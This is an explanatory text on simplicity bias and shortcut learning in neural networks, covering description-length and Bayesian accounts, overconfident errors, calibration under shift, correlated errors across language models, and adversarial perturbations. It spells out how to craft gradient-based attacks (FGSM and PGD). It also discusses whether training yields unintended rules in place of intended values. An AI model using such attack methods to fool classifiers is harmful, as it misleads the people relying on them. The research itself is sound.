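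People show a similar bias. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants had to learn a rule with exceptions. When the examples came in no special order, participants first adopted the rule alone, which accounted for most cases, and added the exceptions later.

How strongly a network favours simple rules depends on its design. Earlier work traced this bias to the ReLU, a component that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with components that favour more complex rules, and performance improved on several kinds of task, including some with shortcuts. The bias can be extreme in transformers, the design behind most language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work from the same year showing that transformers fail to learn the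 underlying rule from some specially constructed noisy data sets.

### Counting the cost in bits

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for when networks learn a complicated rule rather than the simplest one. The formula comes from an old idea in statistics, the minimum description length principle. If two people have the same pictures and one wants to send the other the labels using as few bits as possible, the sender can first transmit a rule that predicts the labels, then whatever is needed to correct its predictions. When the rule gives the correct label probability q, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90%, 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%.

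Some labels are unpredictable under any rule, and that part of the cost is the same for all rules. The rest of a rule's *description length* is

L + N × d,

where L is the number of bits needed to state the rule, N is the number of training examples, and d is the average number of excess bits per example. The hypothesis is that a network ends up with the rule for which this total is lowest.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.02 bits per example, about as much as a rule that is right 99.8% of the time. The intended rule takes 1,100 bits to state and wastes none. The table gives the total number of bits for each, and for a second shortcut that also takes 100 bits to state but fits the data perfectly.

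| Training examples | Imperfect shortcut | Intended rule | Perfect shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 bits | 1,100 bits | 100 bits |
| 50,000 | 1,100 bits | 1,100 bits | 100 bits |
| 200,000 | 4,100 bits | 1,100 bits | 100 bits |

The imperfect shortcut saves 1,000 bits at the start and loses 0.02 bits with each example, so the two rules need the same total number of bits at 1,000/0.02 = 50,000 examples. With fewer examples the network should learn the shortcut, and with more it should learn the intended rule. The perfect shortcut keeps its 1,000-bit advantage however much data the designer collects from the same source. An almost perfect shortcut that gives the wrong answer on 0.001% of inputs loses about 0.00018 bits per example, so the intended rule needs fewer bits only after about 5.5 million examples.

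The formula requires the number of bits needed to state a rule that exists only as a network's weights. Marty and colleagues measure this by how quickly a network learns the rule. They train a network on a few examples and count the extra bits it needs to predict the next batch, compared with the finished model. They then add that batch to the training set, train a new network from scratch, and repeat. The sum of the extra bits is L, so a rule is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples. To measure a rule that uses only one feature, they shuffle all the other features in the training data so that only that one is informative.

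### The coloured digits

They tested the formula on images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was 5 or more, and the images contained up to three clues. The first was the digit's shape, which was the intended basis for the answer. The second was its colour, red or green. The images were split into two groups, or "environments", and the link between colour and answer in one was reversed in the other. The third clue was a watermark in the right-hand column of pixels, chosen at random from a list of patterns for the image's environment. The watermark was unrelated to the digit, but a network that had memorised the lists could use it to identify the environment and then infer the answer from the colour.

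In one setting there was no watermark, shape was always reliable, and three-quarters of the images came from one environment, so a rule based on colour alone was right 75% of the time. In another setting the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a rule based on shape to 85%. The colours followed the flipped labels, so a network that combined colour and watermark could get every answer right, but only by memorising 100 patterns.

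Marty and colleagues trained small networks on data sets of many sizes and used two tests to find out which clue each network had learned. In the first, they used test sets in which only one clue was related to the answer. In the second, they shuffled one clue among ordinary test images and measured how much accuracy fell. A large fall meant that the network had relied on that clue.

In the setting without a watermark, networks with little data relied on colour and those with more data relied on shape, as the formula predicted. The researchers then varied the reliability of the clues and the number of watermark patterns. Across these variations, the data-set sizes at which the formula predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks switched. Also as predicted, networks switched to shape at a smaller data-set size when colour was less reliable, and to the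 watermark at a larger size when there were more watermark patterns.

The agreement is impressive, but it would be more surprising if the complexity of each rule had been measured independently. Marty and colleagues measured it by training networks on one clue at a time, then predicted what similar networks would do when the clues competed. Their result shows that ease of learning, traded off against accuracy as in the formula, predicts which clue a network will rely on. It leaves open whether networks tend to learn rules that are short in a more abstract sense.

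The setting with watermarks also shows that more data can make a model less robust. With a moderate amount of data, the networks classified digits by shape, but with a lot of data they memorised the watermarks instead, because this was more accurate. Such a network may fail in a new environment with watermarks of its own. A designer watching only the held-out score would see it rise above 85% and take that as progress. A network may therefore learn the robust rule only at intermediate data-set sizes, learning a simple shortcut with less data and a complicated one with more. This is why Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a model. To use this protection, a designer would need to know that the intended rule isn't the most accurate one on the training data, as with the skin-cancer classifier that used the doctors' ink.

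The researchers note that their theory compares rules that use entirely separate clues, so it predicts abrupt switches, whereas the networks changed over gradually and used a mixture of clues near the crossing point. They add that real tasks usually have many partly informative clues that interact, and may have no dominant one. Measuring L requires training many networks from scratch, so they used only small networks and toy images.

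### The same trade-off in Bayesian statistics

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different branch of mathematics, singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. Bayesian inference starts with probability spread over all possible settings of a model's weights, then shifts it towards settings that fit the data. The probability of a solution is the total for a region of similar settings, so it depends on how well those settings fit and how many there are.

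If n is the number of examples, the probability of a region is roughly e^(−C), with

C = nℓ + λ ln n.

Here ℓ is the average loss of the best setting in the region, ln is the natural logarithm, and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures the complexity of the solution. It is low when one can change the weights in many ways without raising the loss much, so that a large region computes nearly the same thing. The region with the lower C is more probable. Now compare a simple solution with a more complex one that fits better. Let Δλ be the difference in complexity and Δℓ the difference in loss, both positive. The simple, less accurate solution is more probable as long as

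n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ.

Suppose the complexity gap Δλ is 10 and the loss gap Δℓ is 0.01, so that their ratio is 1,000. The two sides are equal at n ≈ 9,118, because ln 9,118 is about 9.118. Bayesian inference favours the simple solution up to roughly 9,100 examples and the accurate one beyond that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues emphasise that this happens even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, meaning that no other solution has as low a loss. With finite data, the result may still be a simplified version of what the designer wanted.

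If both solutions fit equally well, Δℓ is 0 and the simple one wins for every n, as in the bit-counting account. In the bit-counting example, the perfect shortcut's lead stays at 1,000 bits however much data is added, but in the Bayesian formula the odds in its favour are n^Δλ, so collecting more data from the same source makes the wrong answer more certain. With a complexity gap of 10, the odds are 10^30 to 1 after 1,000 examples and 10^40 to 1 after 10,000.

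It is unclear how far this carries over to real training. The formula is an approximation for large n, and the comparison assumes that the smaller terms it leaves out cancel. More importantly, gradient descent doesn't calculate Bayesian probabilities. It follows one path from one starting point, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it may not end at the most probable weights. They hypothesise that training for more steps has a similar effect to giving Bayesian inference more examples. In support, they cite a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues of small transformers trained on regression problems. The models first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that had memorised the training problems. This order fits the hypothesis, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are worried about the opposite case, in which the simple solution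 is not the one that generalises.

They are also concerned that shrinking a model after training could push it back towards a simple, unintended solution that it had moved away from during training. Developers often shrink models to run on phones or robots, giving up some accuracy for a simpler model.

### What a short rule guarantees

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and has a shorter description than the intended rule. A learner that picks the shortest fitting rule will therefore never pick the intended rule when a shortcut exists.

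One example uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, with two points marked in each graph. In half the training examples, the points form a single ring and the marked points are exactly opposite each other. In the other half, the points form two separate rings with one marked point on each. The intended rule is to answer "yes" only if the marked points are exactly opposite each other on the same ring. Checking whether any path connects the marked points gives the same answers on these examples, and is usually a simpler rule. A ring with its marked points side by side is a distinguishing input, because the intended rule gives "no" and the simpler rule gives "yes".

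There is a good reason for learning algorithms to favour short rules all the same. Few rules are short, so if one of them fits a large training set, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues give the standard theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule r that fits n randomly drawn examples has an error rate of at most

(|r| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where |r| is its length in bits. Take the intended rule of 1,100 bits and the perfect shortcut of 100 bits, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The theorem guarantees an error rate below about 1.5% for the intended rule and below about 0.14% for the shortcut. The shortcut gets a guarantee ten times as strong, and the guarantee is correct, because it covers only inputs from the training distribution.

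Yang and colleagues also show that the explanation a model learns depends on what it can read. They trained two types of transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. Chain-of-thought models wrote all their working in a single text and could read the whole of it. Recursive models opened a fresh text for each sub-problem and passed back only the answer. In each of six experiments, the working contained a planted cue, such as a number returned by an earlier step, that matched the right answer throughout training. Only the chain-of-thought models could read the cue.

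On held-out expressions with the cue intact, the chain-of-thought models got at least 99.7% right in every experiment. When the cue no longer matched the answer, they got between 0.3% and 14.7% right, and between 70% and 99% of their answers agreed with the cue. The recursive models still got at least 86% right. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought model can imitate a recursive one with only a constant factor more parameters, so the failure was not due to a limit on what this kind of model can compute. The chain-of-thought models had everything they needed to apply the intended rule, but the cue was easier to use.

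### Does simplicity bias answer the worry?

Researchers disagree about what simplicity bias means for an older counting argument that advanced AI will go wrong. A vast number of rules fit any training set, as Yudkowsky's calculation for small black-and-white images showed, and the designer intended only one or a few of them. According to the argument, the trained model will therefore almost certainly have learned one of the others.

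Critics reply that this would follow only if all the fitting rules were equally likely, and the experiment with random weights shows that they are not. If the probability of a rule falls as 2^(−K), one rule is as probable as a billion other rules combined that each take 30 bits more to state. Proponents can repair the argument by weighting each rule by its simplicity, but they must then show that the unintended rules carry most of the weight, which counting can't establish. The critics also point out that separate training runs tend to end in similar solutions, and that developers who train language models on human writing, then reward the answers people approve of, mostly get a model that does roughly what they wanted. These results would be hard to explain if the outcome of training were as unpredictable as the counting argument implies.

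Those who still worry accept that training favours simple rules, but they argue that a simple rule need not be the intended one. The data may also contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the labels, so a designer can't tell which rule is simplest by looking at the examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious for human values, because following these properly may take many special cases and fine moral distinctions, while a cruder rule could fit almost all the training data. This is plausible, but they don't measure how complex either rule is. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may already have most of the structure it needs, in which case learning the intended rule would add little complexity.

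The critics are right that knowing how many rules fit the data helps very little in predicting which one training will find. The results with the coloured digits also support their view that training is fairly regular, since the researchers could predict when a network would change from one rule to another. But the network often settled on the wrong rule, and separate runs can share a fault, as the fifty image classifiers did on pixelated photographs. Given simplicity bias, the question is therefore which fitting rule is easiest for a particular learner to learn. Marty and colleagues could answer it because they had made the images themselves and could list every clue, but nobody has such a list for the text of the internet.

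### Simple in which language?

Both sides in that dispute assume that it makes sense to call one rule simpler than another. Sterkenburg and colleagues question this, and they also object to using simplicity to explain why networks generalise. Classical learning theory has theorems about simplicity, but these concern the whole collection of rules that an algorithm can choose from. If the collection is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a rule from it that fits the training data will probably do well on new data from the same source. The experiment with random labels showed that modern networks are not limited in this way. Researchers therefore appeal to the simplicity of the individual rule that the network learned, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects this to generalisation.

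A rule's length is an unreliable measure of its simplicity because it depends on the language used to state the rule. Anyone can invent a language in which a complicated rule has a one-word name and a simple one takes pages. Counting a rule's adjustable numbers is no better. The family of curves y = sin(αx) has only one, α, yet Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of α can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in any way. *Solomonoff induction* makes the broader point that any method of prediction has a simplicity bias under some measure of length, so saying that a network has one is uninformative until someone specifies the measure.

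The theorem that Yang and colleagues use links the length of a single rule to its error rate, and it holds for any language chosen before seeing the data. But it guarantees a low error rate only if a rule that fits the data happens to be short in that language, which the theorem can't ensure. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this objection to a related family of results. They think the missing step is an assumption about the world or the data, for instance that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* treats simplicity more confidently, as a well-defined property of the learning setup, given by the probabilities of the rules the network can compute. This definition doesn't explain why the rules that are probable for a network should be the right ones for a task.

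The experiments still show that networks favoured some rules over others, but whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the learner, and designers can make use of that. The convolutional network could not learn to sort stars and moons by position, and the recursive models could not detect the planted cue. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large and varied collection of data, works in a similar way. For a model that has already learned to recognise digits, the rule based on shape takes fewer bits to describe, so the model should need fewer examples before it stops relying on colour. They did not test this, and pretraining could equally make some shortcuts shorter to describe.

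## Why the errors are confident

Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer, and people often use it to decide which answers to check. This catches many errors on borderline inputs, where confidence tends to be low. But if a classifier has learned an unintended rule, an input that is a clear case under that rule can get a wrong answer with high confidence.

### From score to confidence

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer, then usually applies a formula called *softmax*, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the scores are f₁, …, f_K, the confidence in answer k is

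e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

When there are only two answers, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and the confidence approaches 100% as the gap grows.

Suppose a model sorts stars and moons using two measurements, shape and position. Each is normally 1 when it indicates "star" and −1 when it indicates "moon". Training has given shape a weight of 1 and position a weight of 4, and the model answers "star" if the weighted sum is positive. The gap s is the absolute value of this sum.

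| Picture | Shape | Position | Total | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star in its usual corner | 1 | 1 | 5 | star | 99.3% |
| Star in a moon's corner | 1 | −1 | −3 | moon | 95.3% |
| Star deeper in a moon's corner | 1 | −3 | −11 | moon | 99.998% |

In the last row, an attacker has tripled the position signal by drawing the star further into the corner. The model is now more confident in its wrong answer than in its right answer about an ordinary star.

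Inputs with a total of 0 form the *decision boundary*, where the model switches from one answer to the other. In this model, the gap is proportional to the distance from the boundary, and the attacker's star is 2.2 times as far away as the ordinary one. The confidence depends only on this distance. It would be low for a star drawn halfway between two corners, but the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the designer meant a different rule. A model with a weight of 5 on shape and 0 on position would give the same answer as this one for every training picture, with the same 99.3% confidence, but it would classify both misplaced stars correctly.

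Training also raises confidence. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln of its confidence in the correct answer. This loss never quite reaches 0, so gradient descent keeps raising the confidence even after the model gets every training answer right. The size of the gradient for each weight is proportional to 1 minus that confidence. A model that uses only position, with a weight of 4, is already 98.2% confident on every training picture. The gradient for the shape weight then has a size of 0.018, compared with 0.5 when both weights were 0. This is gradient starvation, which *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives as one reason ordinary classifiers rely on shortcuts.

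### Far from the training data

The attacker's star is a small example of a general result. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input, multiplying all its numbers by a large enough factor brings a ReLU network's confidence in some answer arbitrarily close to 100%.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes its scores by a linear formula within each. As α grows, the input moves in a straight line and eventually enters a region it never leaves, where every score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing score and the others then grows without limit, so softmax gives that answer a probability approaching 1. The theorem requires that no two answers have scores with identical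 slopes in that region, and a normally trained network would almost certainly meet this condition.

Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up random noise until a network classified it with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. But when the researchers brought the scaled noise back into the valid range, these two networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the noise images.

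Some classifiers do become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, gives all answers nearly equal confidence there. For ReLU networks, they added noise images to the training set and penalised confident answers on those images and others close to them. This reduced the share of scaled noise images that the CIFAR-10 network classified with more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4%. But its average confidence on photographs of other kinds of object, from the related CIFAR-100 collection, was 76.4% with or without the extra training. A distinguishing input can look much like the training data, as a star in the wrong corner does, so training a network to be less confident on noise may not make it less confident on such an input.

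### A few pixels are enough

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) measured how little of an ordinary picture a network needs to be confident. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10. For each picture, they blanked out pixels one by one, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% (about 50 pixels) were left. They then tested the networks on the remaining pixels without further training.

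| Network | Accuracy, whole pictures | Accuracy, chosen 5% | Accuracy, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were on average 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident when 95% of the picture was missing than when they saw the whole picture. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these reduced pictures got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see whole pictures.

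Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the chosen pixels, to check whether the search had merely found quirks of particular networks. The new networks correctly classified 92.5% to 95.0% of test pictures reduced in the same way, while networks trained on random pixels got 50% to 54% right. The researchers concluded that the chosen pixels contain real patterns that hold across the whole collection. This test is less decisive than the first, because a trained network had picked the pixels, and its choice of pixels can reveal its answer.

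On ImageNet, a standard network needed only 9% of a picture on average to reach 90% confidence. For one picture of a pizza, pixels showing the edge of the plate and the table were enough. The network could therefore confidently label a round plate with something else on it "pizza", although the ordinary test would mark it correct for identifying a pizza by its plate.

### Doubt about which rule is right

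*Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) distinguishes a single model's uncertainty about an outcome from uncertainty about which model is correct. Softmax expresses only the first kind. Someone about to toss a fair coin has this kind of uncertainty, and examining the coin won't reduce it. If they instead know that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, they are uncertain about which model is correct, and one look at the coin would settle it.

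Bayesian inference can express both, because it keeps a probability for every rule it considers. For two rules, the calculation is

final odds = starting odds × (probability of the data under the shortcut) / (probability of the data under the intended rule).

If both rules predict every training label, the training data doesn't change the odds between them. A learner that starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shortcut therefore ends at 1,000 to 1, however many examples it receives. On an input where the rules disagree, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. A learner that favours simple rules can easily start with such odds, because the shortcut only has to be about ten bits shorter than the intended rule. With even starting odds, the learner would give each answer 50%, which would at least alert someone to the ambiguity.

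A few training inputs for which the shortcut and the intended explanation predict different labels would quickly shift the odds away from the shortcut. If the learner assumes that 1% of labels are wrong, each such input, when correctly labelled, divides the odds in favour of the shortcut by 99. Two of them would change the odds from 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shortcut to about 10 to 1 against it.

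Christiano discusses the same situation in terms of "skeptical" hypotheses, which differ greatly from the truth but make the same predictions in almost all cases. Almost no evidence distinguishes them from the truth, so one that starts out nearly as likely as the truth stays that way. His example is the hypothesis that the world is a computer simulation, which looks just like an ordinary world until somebody stops or alters the program. An AI system that expected the simulation to end within minutes might behave very strangely. If the simulation didn't end, the hypothesis would lose probability. A system that keeps learning can therefore make only a limited number of such mistakes, provided it gave the truth a reasonable probability to begin with. This limit doesn't prevent the first mistake, and it doesn't apply to a model that no longer learns.

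Giving a real network a Bayesian treatment can make it less accurate when its inputs change. For *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled many settings of a network's weights in proportion to their Bayesian probability and averaged the predictions. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black and have the value 0, so the weights attached to them have no effect in training. The paper proves that such weights keep their starting distribution, so each sampled network has random values there. If noise later brightens the corner pixels, those random weights distort the answer. Ordinary training penalises large weights and so sets the unused ones near 0. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and an ordinarily trained network 69%, although the Bayesian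 average had done better on the normal test.

### When several models agree

A way to detect uncertainty about the rule that takes less computation is to use an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random seeds, whose predictions are averaged. If the members learned different rules, they will disagree on distinguishing inputs and the average confidence will fall. Carter and colleagues found some evidence that networks can learn different rules. When they kept only the 5% of pixels that one ResNet18 had needed, a second ResNet18 trained on the same pictures classified only 25.8% of the images correctly, so the two networks must have relied on different details.

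Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9), and coloured the training images by group as a shortcut. They showed the networks zeros, which belong to none of the groups. When the colour was a reliable enough shortcut, each network was almost fully confident, but the networks often chose different groups, so comparing their answers revealed a problem that no single network's confidence did. In another version, where a single coloured pixel marked the group in every training image, the networks began to agree as training went on. Wimmer and colleagues note that a shortcut causes no disagreement if every network learns the same one. If all three then give the same answer with 95% confidence, their average confidence is still 95%. Researchers can also train the networks to disagree.

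Language models often make the same errors, even when different companies built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to agree on wrong answers if they have the same developer or design, or if both are more accurate.

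Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Agreement from a second company's model is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models tend to make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 this rises to 4.2%, and with 0.26 to 3.3%. The real models were less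 accurate than in this example, and mixing families reduced the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

### Why calibration does not carry over

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

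Calibration, like test accuracy, depends on both the model and the source of its inputs. Suppose a model classifies pictures of stars and moons by position alone, and position gives the right answer for 95% of pictures from its original source. If its confidence is always 95%, it is perfectly calibrated on that source. On a source where stars and moons appear equally often in every corner, its confidence is still 95% but its accuracy is 50%, so the calibration error is 45 percentage points. If an attacker supplies only distinguishing inputs, where position gives the wrong answer, its accuracy is 0% and the error is 95 points.

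The standard fix, *temperature scaling*, divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended it after finding that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer errors. Dividing by 2 in the earlier example lowers the three confidences to 92.4%, 81.8% and 99.6%. The attacker's star still gets the highest confidence, and no other divisor would change that order.

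Early comparisons, beginning with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), found that calibration worsens along with accuracy when the data change. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image model designs were *under*confident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Damaging the photographs, such as with blur or noise, generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, which at first brought the newer models closer to calibration. Temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence that had offset this rise. For one model, EVA, calibration error was 1.8 points higher with scaling than without it at the second-highest level of damage, and 3.4 points higher at the highest.

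Better methods do improve calibration on new data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a new hospital scanner. Starting from a large pretrained model and averaging several models both helped. For single models, adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data also helped, but it often worsened calibration on data from the original source. The new images were not chosen to cause errors, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform against an attacker.

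Calibration also transfers poorly in language models. They are usually trained to reason with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as knowledge. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a penalty from the reward, (1 − q)² if the answer was right and q² if it was wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%. Training with the penalty cut the calibration error to 3 points on the kind of question used in training, from 37 with the usual reward. On six other sets of questions, however, the error was 21 points, though this was still much better than the 46 with the usual reward. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on a standard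 set of school mathematics problems improved calibration on a harder version, but corrections fitted on the harder version generally made it worse on the standard set.

A model's confidence can far exceed its success rate on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they excluded unsuitable ones, 87 remained, with an average estimate of 61.7%. The model settled nine, or 10.3%. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, since choosing problems with high estimates tends to pick ones that the model overrated. The high estimates often rested on a plausible first step that didn't lead to a full proof. That kind of error needn't involve an unintended rule. The estimates still carried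 some information, since the 17 problems rated at 75% or more included four of the nine that the model settled.

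## What adversarial perturbations exploit

An attacker can take a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly, change its pixels by amounts too small to notice, and get a confident wrong answer. Such a change is called an *adversarial perturbation*. Researchers disagree about why these changes work. Some think the network has learned real patterns in the data that people don't notice, which would make the errors a case of an unintended explanation. Others think the fault lies in how networks store what they learn.

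### Finding a harmful change

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss on fixed pictures. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, x′ is the altered picture, y is the correct label, θ is the network's weights, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function turns positive numbers into 1 and negative numbers into −1, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by ε, the size limit, in the direction that raises the loss.

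*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that this method is meant to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. A stronger attack, *projected gradient descent*, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. If a step takes a pixel value more than ε from the original, the attack moves it back to the limit. Some versions limit the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, instead of the change to each pixel. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces y with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

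Goodfellow and colleagues changed a well-known network's classification of a photograph by altering each pixel by at most about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. On handwritten digits, they altered each pixel by at most a quarter of the range from black to white, which still left the digits easy to read. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

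### Many weak clues

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect of adversarial perturbations by the way small changes add up. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker shifts n inputs by ε, each in the harmful direction, the total changes by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically changes by only about εm√n. For 10,000 inputs, the chosen directions have about 100 times the effect of random ones. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

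Suppose a model has to tell two classes apart using 10,000 independent features. Each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. One feature alone predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so it is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, which makes it 99.87% accurate.

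An attacker now shifts every feature against the label by 0.06, which is 6% of its standard deviation. Each feature's mean becomes −0.03, the mean of the sum becomes −300, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. If each feature instead moved 0.06 up or down at random, the sum would typically change by about 6 and accuracy would stay almost the same. Only about one in a billion ordinary inputs would have a sum of −300 or lower, so a test set would almost certainly contain none.

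The table adds a strong feature with a mean of 3 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy after a shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Sum of 10,000 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 99.87% | 99.84% |
| Most accurate weighting of all features | 99.999% | 48% |

A person who can see only the strong feature would consider it the intended explanation. Adding the weak features reduces errors on a million ordinary inputs from about 1,350 to about 11, so a designer who goes by test accuracy would choose the combined rule. But the same shift reduces that rule's accuracy to chance.

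### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this happens in real photographs. The paper defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number f(x) to an input x. If the label y is 1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) over the training distribution is positive. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the most harmful permitted change to each input. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. Each weak feature in the example is non-robust, because its average falls from 0.03 to −0.03 under attack. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a network for using such features.

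To test whether real data contain them, the researchers first trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then chose a wrong class for each training picture and used projected gradient descent to alter the picture until the network assigned it to that class. The limit on the change came to about 2 brightness levels out of 255 for a typical pixel value. They relabelled each altered picture with the wrong class, so a cat altered towards "deer" had the label "deer". To a person, the results looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

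Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

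In the version in the last row, every picture that looked like a cat had the label "deer", so a network that learned from what people can see would have called the cats in the test set deer. To get 43.7% of the photographs right, when guessing gives 10%, the second network must have learned something true about cats from the alterations. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, learning those quirks would not have helped the second network on untouched photographs. The result supports the view that the first network had learned real patterns that people don't notice. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with shifted ones.

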